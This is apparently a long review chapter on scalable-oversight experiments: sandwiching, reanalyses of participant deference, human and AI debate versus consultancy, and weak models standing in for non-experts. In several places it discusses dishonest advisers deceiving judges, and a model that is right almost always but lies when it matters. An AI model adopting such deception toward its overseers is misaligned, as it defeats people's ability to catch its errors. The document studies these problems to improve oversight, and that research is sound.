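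The samples were small. With four people answering the same 100 questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of two to four points, depending on how often the four missed the same questions. A ten-point lead over the model is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the 40% and 37% figures are rough.

### How narrowly the model qualified

Sandwiching requires a model that performs better than the non-experts. On MMLU, the plain model scored 57.2%, the same as the average unaided participant. It scored higher only when the researchers put questions in the prompt with solutions from the answer key. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that this made those scores somewhat artificially strong, but thought the comparison was reasonable because the participants also saw correct answers as they went along. Even the best model score, 65.6%, was no better than a vote among four unaided participants.

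The averages also exclude one participant on each task. The person excluded from the MMLU average scored 84% without help, and the one excluded from the QuALITY average scored 89%, while the other four participants on that task averaged 49%. Both had scored higher than the model's best result, so neither was a non-expert in the sense the experiment required. The researchers could not completely rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

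With the outliers put back, the average on MMLU is about 63%, above the model's score with five solved examples. The average on QuALITY, the story task, rises to about 57%, still below the plain model's 59.2%. QuALITY therefore met the requirement more clearly, because of the time limit.

Removing the two participants was defensible, but it makes it harder to see when assistance fails, which Bowman and colleagues listed among the limitations of their results. Someone who already knows 84% of the answers might gain nothing from an assistant that is wrong a third of the time, or might do worse by listening to it. Both participants had already answered their 100 questions with the assistant, because the unaided round came second, but the reported results do not include those answers.

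### Departures from Cotra's design

Bowman and colleagues described a full sandwiching project as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it does the task well. In the outer loop, experts check whether the non-experts were right, and the researchers improve the method and start again. The goal is a method that lets non-experts succeed in the inner loop on the first attempt, because with a sufficiently advanced model there would be no experts to run the outer loop.

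Bowman and colleagues said their 2022 experiment relaxed this design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not train it or look inside it. Success therefore meant a person and a model answering well together, whereas Cotra had wanted a model that performed well on its own after non-experts trained it. Bowman and colleagues thought success under this restriction would be nearly as strong evidence, partly because developers could probably use the team's answers to train the model afterward.

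They also used answer keys in place of experts. This made the experiment much easier to run, but it removed Cotra's first stage, in which experts train the model to show what it can do under good supervision. Without that stage, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap came from poor supervision and how much from things the model did not know. On MMLU, participants covered 40% of the distance to human experts, but the assistant's own ceiling may have been well below 90%, in which case they covered more than 40% of the distance to the best it could do.

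In a further departure from the original proposal, the researchers showed participants the correct answer after every question. They called this a compromise, because they wanted participants to find out which strategies worked and to try new ones. They doubted that the feedback taught anyone much about the subjects, because the questions were so varied, and accuracy with the assistant improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. Participants also used the assistant before they worked unaided, so anything they learned in the first round would have helped them in the second and reduced the assistant's measured benefit.

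But the feedback did tell participants how often the assistant was right. People supervising a model on questions nobody can answer would not have this information, and would have to decide for themselves when their method was reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues planned to let participants in later studies practice on a different task instead.

### Confident errors

Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons not to conclude that conversation would be good enough for supervising more capable systems. Three were discussed above: the relaxed design, with its unambiguous multiple-choice questions; the revealed answers; and the excluded participants. They also noted that direct questions might fail to draw out much of what a model knows, and that better incentives or tools for examining its internal workings might bring out more. Another concern was that multiple-choice questions are fairly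 common on the web, so the model had some training on the kind of task it was helping with. Oversight, however, will probably matter most when people ask a model for something quite different from what it was trained to do.

The most worrying limitation was that participants were sometimes sure of wrong answers. The assistant raised their accuracy on MMLU from 57% to 75%, but it raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

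The weighted vote's bigger problem was overconfidence. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the four participants' combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. The vote was right on 78% of all 100 questions, so near-certainty was a poor guide to which answers to trust. On QuALITY, 88% of the most confident answers were correct. A likely reason for the overconfidence is that multiplying people's probabilities treats their errors as independent. All four participants had consulted the same assistant, and the same false claim could have persuaded several of them.

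In one conversation, a participant had to say which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and colleagues. The participant followed what looks like good practice, first asking for general background, then testing individual answers as true-or-false statements and resetting the conversation each time. The assistant said that laissez-faire leadership had produced the least work and democratic leadership the most. After a reset, it also rejected authoritarian leadership, the standard textbook answer, and the participant chose "democratic."

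One clue was that the last reply ranked "participative" leadership above both authoritarian and democratic leadership, which did not fit the earlier claim that the democratic group had come first. But both replies counted against authoritarian leadership, and a participant who did not know the experiment could easily have taken that for confirmation. Checking a model's answers for consistency catches errors it makes only some of the time, but is much less useful against a mistake it repeats whenever someone asks.

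### Did questioning the assistant help?

On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant on facts but to be wary of its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Several found it useful to ask for definitions before revealing the question, so that an early wrong answer would not influence them. They also recommended asking the assistant about each choice separately and resetting in between. If these habits explained the results, the experiment would be good evidence that non-experts can learn to supervise a model that knows more than they do.

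In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2022 test and ran two experiments of their own. The 2022 team gave them the original transcripts and data from an unpublished replication with a stronger model.

On MMLU, answers tended to be less accurate after longer conversations. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong, and each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages. They were also less likely to be right if they sent more than one message or if they reset the conversation at least once. The pattern was stronger in the replication, where participants averaged 3.61 messages for right answers and 5.80 for wrong ones.

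Recchia and colleagues suggested that participants may often have followed a simple rule: they answered the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise deferred to the model, accepting its answer without a check that could have overturned it. Someone who follows this rule sends no messages on familiar questions and perhaps one on unfamiliar ones, and never needs to judge the model's argument.

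### Why answering or deferring can beat both

This rule can outperform both the person and the model. Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. A person knows the answers to 40 and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 of those right. The model gets 60% right both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't.

| Who answers | The 40 questions the person knows | The other 60 | Total correct |
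|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Model alone | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Person answers or defers | 40 | 36 | 76 |

Together, the person and the model score 16 points higher than the model alone and 21 points higher than the person alone. But on the 60 unfamiliar questions, the person accepts all 24 of the model's wrong answers.

If *k* is the share of questions the person knows, and *e* is the model's error rate on those questions, then the gain over the model alone is

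gain = *k* × *e*.

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percentage points. The gain comes only from questions where the person already knows better than the model, so it shrinks as the model improves. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same person would add only two points. A person who knew only what the model also knew would add none, and sandwiching is supposed to prepare people for that situation.

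The 2022 scores give a rough estimate of how much the rule could explain. If unaided participants guessed at random whenever they did not know an MMLU answer, their average score of 57.2% means they knew about 43 answers in every 100. If they kept those and accepted the plain model's answers on the other 57, of which it got 57.2% right, they would score 43 + 32.6, or about 76%. They actually scored 75.4% with the assistant.

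The close match is partly luck. The rule would probably have done somewhat worse in practice, because people do not always know which of their answers are right, and questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. Better prompting would raise the estimate. Still, participants could have achieved most of the gain on MMLU without any skill at spotting the model's errors.

### How far the reanalysis goes

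The message counts do not prove that this is what happened. Hard questions probably led to longer conversations. Participants may have questioned the assistant most when they had good reason to doubt it, and the questioning may have helped even if they still got those questions wrong more often than easy ones. Their behavior also fits poorly with the simplest version of the rule. Even on questions they got right, they averaged between four and five messages, which is a lot for someone who has decided to accept whatever the assistant says.

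The statistical evidence from the original experiment is also fairly weak. The tests treated 399 conversations as independent, although they came from only four people answering the same 100 questions. A single participant who happened to know more and chat less than the others could produce some of the pattern. The replication makes this less likely. A more direct test would count how often participants who did not know the answer rejected the assistant's advice when it was wrong.

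Recchia and colleagues claimed only that the rule "likely contributed" to the positive results, which seems about right. They did not need to show that participants never assessed the assistant's arguments, because the original experiment could not separate good assessment from useful prior knowledge.

This weakens one of the original paper's inferences in particular. Bowman and colleagues considered the model misaligned if it could do better than it did when simply asked. They conceded that testing the model alone was a fairly weak way to show this, and they took the improvement from adding people as initial evidence of misalignment. But if people raised the MMLU score by supplying facts the model lacked, the improvement is not evidence that the model had hidden ability. Cotra and Demski had discussed in 2021 how difficult it is to distinguish a model that could give good answers but doesn't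 from one that lacks the ability.

The results on the stories hold up better. Recchia and colleagues found no significant relationship between conversation length and accuracy, either in the original data or in the replication. They pointed out that participants could not know a story's plot and had no time to read it, so answering from their own knowledge would rarely have worked. Unaided participants did find some answers in five minutes, but the estimate used for MMLU gives about 72% on QuALITY, below the 76.8% that assisted participants achieved. Even 72% overstates what the rule could achieve, because someone who spent all five minutes searching would have no time to consult the assistant.

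The transcripts contain some evidence that participants checked the assistant's replies on this task. In one randomly chosen conversation, about a space patrol captain, the participant asked for a quotation and received a passage that did not contain the answer. The participant then asked whether the captain was ever mugged, and the assistant said yes and described a battle with a space pirate. The participant kept asking about other details and eventually chose the right answer. One conversation is weak evidence, but in this one the participant had to notice when a reply did not answer the question.

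The 2022 experiment still supports its more modest conclusion that researchers could begin running such tests with the models they had. It also showed that, whatever the reason, people with a chat assistant could score higher on two difficult sets of questions than either the people or the assistant alone. The reanalysis removes most of the support that the MMLU results gave to the stronger conclusion that conversation helped non-experts judge answers they did not understand.

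Bowman and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis. But Bowman (2023) had already described a change of direction that would address part of the problem, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, slides for an alignment workshop. The research now focused mainly on debate, and Bowman wanted questions hard enough that "smart, careful, well-resourced judges" would still have to rely on the debaters. The benchmark was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Judges who know few of the answers gain little by answering when they can and deferring when they cannot. The harder questions were also hard for the models, though, and Bowman said in the slides that full demonstrations of AI debate on GPQA would have to wait for better models.

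## Later experiments with human judges

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, the method Bowman had turned to, as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot answer themselves. Two equally capable models debate, and training rewards the one whose answer the judge picks. The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. If so, the judge only has to recognize a flaw in an argument when the opponent points it out.

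Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Researchers usually assign that answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time, and the judge has to work out whether the adviser is right.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a debate about a science fiction story. The question was what mattered most to an alien ship carrying human captives. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was the same except that the recipients were bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer noted that the ship had more than one master, and argued that wanting captives undamaged is typical of bounty hunters. The opponent replied that the story never mentions bounty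 hunters, and quoted the ship's explanation that its masters wanted to question and examine the passengers.

A judge who heard only the argument for bounty hunters might well accept it. In a consultancy, the judge could ask whether the story mentions bounty hunters, but would have to think of the question, and the adviser would have a strong incentive to evade it.

### Debates that did not help readers

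Earlier in 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had tried a simpler version with one argument for each answer and no rebuttals (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). They took stories from QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues also used, and kept two answers per question. Fourteen professional writers wrote the arguments and supported each with up to three short quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

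The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds with each story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and was the one careful readers found most tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone. Adding the quotations raised this to 73.3%, but adding the arguments as well did not raise it further (71.7%).

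In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was partly to blame, because neither argument responded to the other. For the two-turn experiment, they hired ten people to write counterarguments to the existing arguments. They also replaced the crowd workers with 16 freelancers, the better-performing half of a trial group, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment.

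Judges who saw the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges would score better by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments still made almost no difference. Judges who had read the arguments and rebuttals gave wrong answers to 13.3% of questions, compared with 13.7% for those who saw no arguments.

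Both experiments kept two parts of the sandwiching design. The judges knew less than their advisers, if only because of the time limit, and people who had read the whole story supplied the expert reference answers. But the advisers were people standing in for AI models, and no one trained a model on the judges' decisions.

### Two advisers against one

A year later, researchers at the same university reported the opposite result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). This time the judges could not read any of the story. The researchers recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. Debaters could read the whole story and quote up to 250 characters of it per turn. The software highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the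 judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue, which slightly lowered their score.

Michael and colleagues called this a variant of sandwiching, with skilled human debaters standing in for future AI systems. They also tried GPT-4 as the adviser.

| Advisers | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
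| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

Judges had almost no idea of the answer beforehand, so an unaided judge would have scored about 50%. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. With human advisers, judges scored 84% in debate, which closed 80% of the gap between an unaided judge and a fully informed one, or (84 − 50) / (92.5 − 50), while consultancy closed 56%.

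The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked or misused important evidence. Michael and colleagues expected debate's advantage to grow with more capable advisers, who would hide evidence better when dishonest and make fewer mistakes when honest.

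GPT-4's results fit this explanation. The model was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled the judge in 40% of cases. GPT-4 was also a weak debater that often repeated quotations, so having a second copy argue against the first added little.

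The accuracy figures make the judges look more dependable than they were. If *p* is the probability the judge gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds, the judge's score was

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1, while one who was 95% sure of the wrong answer would score about −4.3. Average scores were −0.89 in human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where judges would have done better on average by saying 50% at the start and stopping. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

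The ten-point lead for human debate is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and the test treats the sessions as independent although they all came from the same 19 people. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, when the mix of participants had changed. They ran some checks for this, but the difference in timing still makes the size of the lead uncertain.

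### Debate between stronger models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clearer advantage for debate, this time with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges could not see the story but knew which quotations were genuine.

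Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% after a consultancy, and 88% after a debate. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so an informed reader would probably score between 89% and 100%. Debate closed at least 70% of the gap between unaided judges and informed readers, and consultancy closed at least 45%.

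Judges in debates also had a better sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were correct. Judges tended to be underconfident, unlike the participants in Bowman and colleagues' test. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy.

Khan and colleagues relied less on the expert reference than the earlier researchers had. They chose 21 judges from 30 candidates by how well the candidates agreed with one another and explained their decisions, not by how often they were right. After initial training, they also stopped telling the judges whether their answers were correct, whereas Bowman and colleagues had given such feedback throughout.

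The knowledge gap between judge and adviser was still artificial, because it came from hiding the story from the judge. Khan and colleagues pointed out that their setup depended on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge could not tell. They also noted that developers had trained these models to be honest, so the results might not apply to a model trying to deceive.

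### Why the results changed

Debate helped with GPT-4-Turbo but not with GPT-4, probably because the debaters were better. Weak debating is a less convincing explanation for the failures in 2022, because the writers in those studies were paid professionals with a financial reason to persuade, and reviewers gave their arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10.

The number of turns does not explain much either. Adding rebuttals did not help the judges in Parrish and colleagues' study. Some back-and-forth may still be useful, because the judges in Michael and colleagues' study had stopped after one round in a quarter of the human debates they got wrong.

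Quotations matter more than arguments. In the 2022 studies, the comparison group also saw the quotations both sides had chosen, so the experiments measured only what the arguments added. In the later studies, judges learned about the story only from their advisers, so the measured benefit of debate included the effect of the evidence as well as the arguments. Khan and colleagues separated the two effects using a model as the judge, and it was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Parrish and colleagues had found a similar but smaller difference with human judges.

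The studies also used different comparison conditions. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has the best evidence from both sides, while Michael, Khan and their colleagues asked whether two opposing advisers are better than one who may be lying. Two opposing advisers could be better than one even if arguments don't help someone who already has the best evidence, so the results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

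In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears both sides and each side can answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these two effects with "double consultancy," in which the judge, here a model, reads a consultancy for each answer but the advisers never respond to each other. On easy questions the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for nearly all of debate's lead over single consultancy on easy questions and about 60% of it on hard ones. The Michael and Khan studies did not test double consultancy with human judges, so some of the benefit they attribute to debate may come from hearing both sides.

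### An adviser that is usually right

The AI models people normally use are usually right, rather than wrong half the time, and users know this. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the 2022 data and also ran two experiments under this condition. In the second, they told participants that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

Study 1 had 192 online participants. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose questions that GPT-4 answered with 75% accuracy and that most participants would know little about. Participants discussed each question with an older model, GPT-3.5. The model's direct answers, recorded beforehand, were right on exactly three of each participant's four questions. Half of the participants also read GPT-4's arguments for both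 answers before the conversation.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% if they had always accepted the model's direct answer, and the difference was statistically significant. Participants who read both arguments scored 73%, and those who did not scored 69%. The researchers had predicted that the arguments would improve overall accuracy more than conversation alone did, but the data did not support this.

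When the model was wrong, however, participants who had read the arguments for both sides were more accurate than those who had not. The arguments also made people more cautious about the model's answer. After the conversation, the odds participants gave that answer had risen about threefold on average among those who had read the arguments, and about fivefold among the others. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the accuracy comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. It is still the most encouraging result in the two studies, because the purpose of oversight is to catch wrong answers.

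They also read the 72 conversations in which the participant's final answer was right and the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had given the correct answer this time. In 40, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. So some non-experts did learn something by questioning the model.

### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

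Participants in Study 2 had more time and could use outside sources. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they read a long answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. On a Lojban translation, for example, the list suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options.

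The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful to a non-expert, so this was a weak test of whether better guidance might help.

Another ten people answered the questions using only web searches, without GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the pattern is consistent with deference in the main groups. Anyone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would score exactly 75%, while people working alone would do much better or much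 worse depending on their skill.

Participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. A long answer contains many claims, and participants may have become more confident in its conclusion each time they confirmed one, even if the mistake was in another. The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not remove the effect.

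Misleading evidence may be part of the explanation, along with bias. GPT-4 probably made mistakes on questions where the available evidence is misleading, and that evidence could mislead a careful researcher too. Comparing participants who had seen GPT-4's answer with those who had not, on just those questions, would help separate the two explanations, but it would require more than ten people who had not seen the answer. The published version of the paper appropriately limits its null results to the simple methods and settings tested.

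These experiments kept more of Cotra's design than the debates about stories did. Participants lacked real expertise, and specialists verified the answers in Study 2. Recchia and colleagues also tried to use people's efforts to produce a better model, which no other researchers in this section tried with their human judges. After Study 1, they gave GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation and told it to imitate that person's questioning on 72 new questions, on which it usually scored 75%. The best conversation raised this to 84.9%, but with 192 participants to choose from, some of that gain may be luck. After Study 2, they fine-tuned a later model, GPT-4o, on records of how the two best researchers had worked. It did no better than when they asked it the questions directly.

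### Recent trials

In a 2025 study at Google DeepMind, people and an AI system together did better than the AI system alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. The researchers scored both people and AI against labels from high-quality human raters. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time. Ordinary raters were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

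The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the human majority. That left 280 sentences for people, about 15% of the total. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences instead of the AI's raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

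Accuracy on those 280 sentences rose to 91.3% when raters could see the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. When they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This resembles Parrish and colleagues' finding that quotations helped readers more than arguments did. But as raters gained experience, evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance began to make them less accurate.

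Jain and colleagues' study meets the basic requirement that the model outperform its overseers. But the researchers used the reference labels to choose the confidence cutoff, which is a kind of expert help that sandwiching is meant to exclude. This probably matters little here, because a range of other cutoffs also gave better results than the AI alone. It would matter more on a task with no reference labels, where nobody could check whether the model's confidence was reliable.

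The results for code are less encouraging. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger test of debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their five experiments had 507 participants, and the advisers were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, instead of hiding a text from the judges. They also arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant judged one case, choosing between a true and a false statement before and after hearing the arguments.

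Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but judges in the debate group started below 50%, which left them more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance, and so could the debate group's final score being above 50%. The experiment is decent evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it works better than consultancy.

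Carro and colleagues also tested a suggestion from the UK government's AI Security Institute that debates should have several judges. When they combined judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score for human judges in the study. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining separate votes seems to work better than discussion, at least when the discussion lasts three to ten minutes.

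Two other studies tested how judges' beliefs and the style of an argument affect the outcome. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 assessed factual claims about the disease. Both groups were more accurate after a debate between AI models than after a consultancy, but those with mainstream views benefited more. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that the way AI debaters presented their case swayed human judges even when the evidence stayed the same.

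| Study | Why the judges knew less | Advisers | Source of the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds with the story | Professional writers | Readers with no time limit |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Five minutes with the story | Professional writers | Readers with no time limit |
| Michael and colleagues | No access to the story | Students and researchers; GPT-4 | Readers with no time limit |
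| Khan and colleagues | No access to the story | GPT-4-Turbo | Readers with no time limit |
| Recchia and colleagues | Little knowledge of law, medicine or Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Answer key, which specialists verified in Study 2 |
| Jain and colleagues | Less accurate than the AI at checking facts | An AI fact-checker with web search | High-quality human raters |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar scientific subjects | Claude Opus 4.5 | The researchers' answer key |

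### The right baseline

Whether these methods worked depends heavily on what they are compared with. An unaided person is the easiest baseline to beat, because almost any contact with a better-informed adviser helps. Khan and colleagues' judges gained 18 points from a consultant who was lying half the time. In Recchia and colleagues' Study 1, participants gained 16 points but still did worse than the model they were supposed to check.

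A consultant who is wrong half the time makes a harder test, because a judge who accepts every answer scores only 50%. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case for training on human feedback, in which a model learns to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But that model is usually trying to give the right answer, so a closer match is open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it chooses.

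In Michael and colleagues' study, judges caught dishonest human consultants 60% of the time. Since their overall accuracy with consultants was 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. Suppose those two rates, and the 84% accuracy in debates, stayed the same while the consultant was right more often.

| How often the consultant is right | Accept every answer | Question the consultant | Hold a debate |
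|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 85% | 84% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% | 84% |

Debate is the best option when the adviser is unreliable and the worst when the adviser is nearly always right. In practice the rates would change, since judges would probably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right. But a reliable adviser also seems to have done better than debate in Khan and colleagues' study. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it had the full story and was not told to argue for a side, while human judges answered 88% correctly after a debate.

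When a model is meant to answer accurately, the fair baseline is to ask it and accept its answer. Cotra wanted non-experts to get better performance from a model than simple methods could, and this is the simplest method. An oversight method that scores lower has made the result worse, however much the person learned. Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model. Jain and colleagues' raters did beat the AI's own answers by 3.6 points, but the gain came mostly from leaving the AI's answers unchanged when its confidence was high.

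But deference is a poor baseline for testing oversight of a model that deceives people. Such a model might be right 99% of the time and lie only when it mattered. A method that caught half of those lies would be very valuable even if it lowered overall accuracy by a few points, yet it would look like a failure if researchers compared only averages. The half-wrong consultant gives them enough wrong answers to study. Researchers can get the benefits of both comparisons by reporting accuracy separately for cases where the adviser is right and cases where it is wrong. Anyone can then work out how the method would perform with a more or less reliable model. In Study 1, this breakdown revealed a benefit of showing people both arguments that the overall score had hidden.

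## Experiments in which models or people stood in for a missing party

In Parrish and colleagues' debates, and in most of Michael and colleagues', people argued the cases that an AI system would eventually argue. The idea of using such stand-ins is older than sandwiching. At first, people stood in for models that were not yet good enough. Once models had improved, researchers had weak models stand in for people.

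### People in place of models

Language models could not yet debate in ordinary language in 2019, so researchers had tested AI debate only on toy problems. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Amanda Askell and Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed AI debate with two others, suggested that two people debate before a human judge until models were ready to take over. Software designers use a similar technique called "Wizard of Oz," in which a person secretly plays a machine that hasn't been built yet, but in these debates the judge would know the debaters were human.

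They saw no reason to wait for better models, because the judge would be human either way: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." Social scientists could immediately start studying whether people recognize the better argument.

Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Testing two randomly chosen debaters would not settle this, because an honest amateur might beat a dishonest amateur but lose to a practiced liar. The researchers have to know the right answer while the judge does not, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The judge also needs something to check, so two people who saw a coin land cannot usefully debate the result before a judge who did not see it.

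In their prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge did not. One debater told the truth about the animal and the other lied. Both could draw rectangles to illustrate their claims, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. In informal games the honest player usually won, by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could settle it. But a judge could also expose the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people find it hard to invent details quickly. An AI debater might not find this hard, so honest players' success in these games is weak evidence about debates between models.

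They also tried debates between experts on questions from theoretical computer science. In the first, even the layperson who sat in on the debate believed the dishonest expert, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never noticed. In the second, a judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest expert. Two informal trials are weak evidence, but the first shows that a debate can fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the arguments.

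They worried mainly that experiments with people would make debate look better than it is, partly because experts have practice explaining the truth but little practice lying. But the dishonest human advisers in Michael and colleagues' consultancies fooled judges far more often than GPT-4 did, and there is no reason to expect people to keep that advantage as models improve.

### Weak models in place of people

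By 2022 AI companies had capable models, and organizing the human participants was the slow part. Bowman, who was then setting up sandwiching experiments, wrote that a trial with enough people to give clear results usually took several weeks to arrange. Several people had asked whether a weaker language model could play the non-expert instead. Bowman thought this could work for many experiments and called it "artificial sandwiching." Once researchers had a promising setup, they could test a new oversight strategy in a few hours.

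Artificial sandwiching has three prerequisites:

- a task that many people could not do on their own;
- an assistant model that seems to have the skills for the task but does not reliably use them when asked;
- a second model, limited so that it cannot do the task alone, but good enough to make a real attempt at supervising.

In one of Bowman's examples, a small model judges a debate between two larger ones on exam questions. In the other, a model that can read only a little text at a time questions a model that can read a whole document. The questioning model is warned beforehand that the other model's answers are not always trustworthy.

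Bowman's main worry was that the two models might differ in ability but not in aims. If they are small and large versions of the same assistant, the small one's best strategy is to ask the large one for the answer and accept it, so the experiment would have no oversight problem to study. Researchers might have to create a conflict deliberately, as they do in debates when they assign one debater the wrong answer. But then they could test only methods built around such a conflict.

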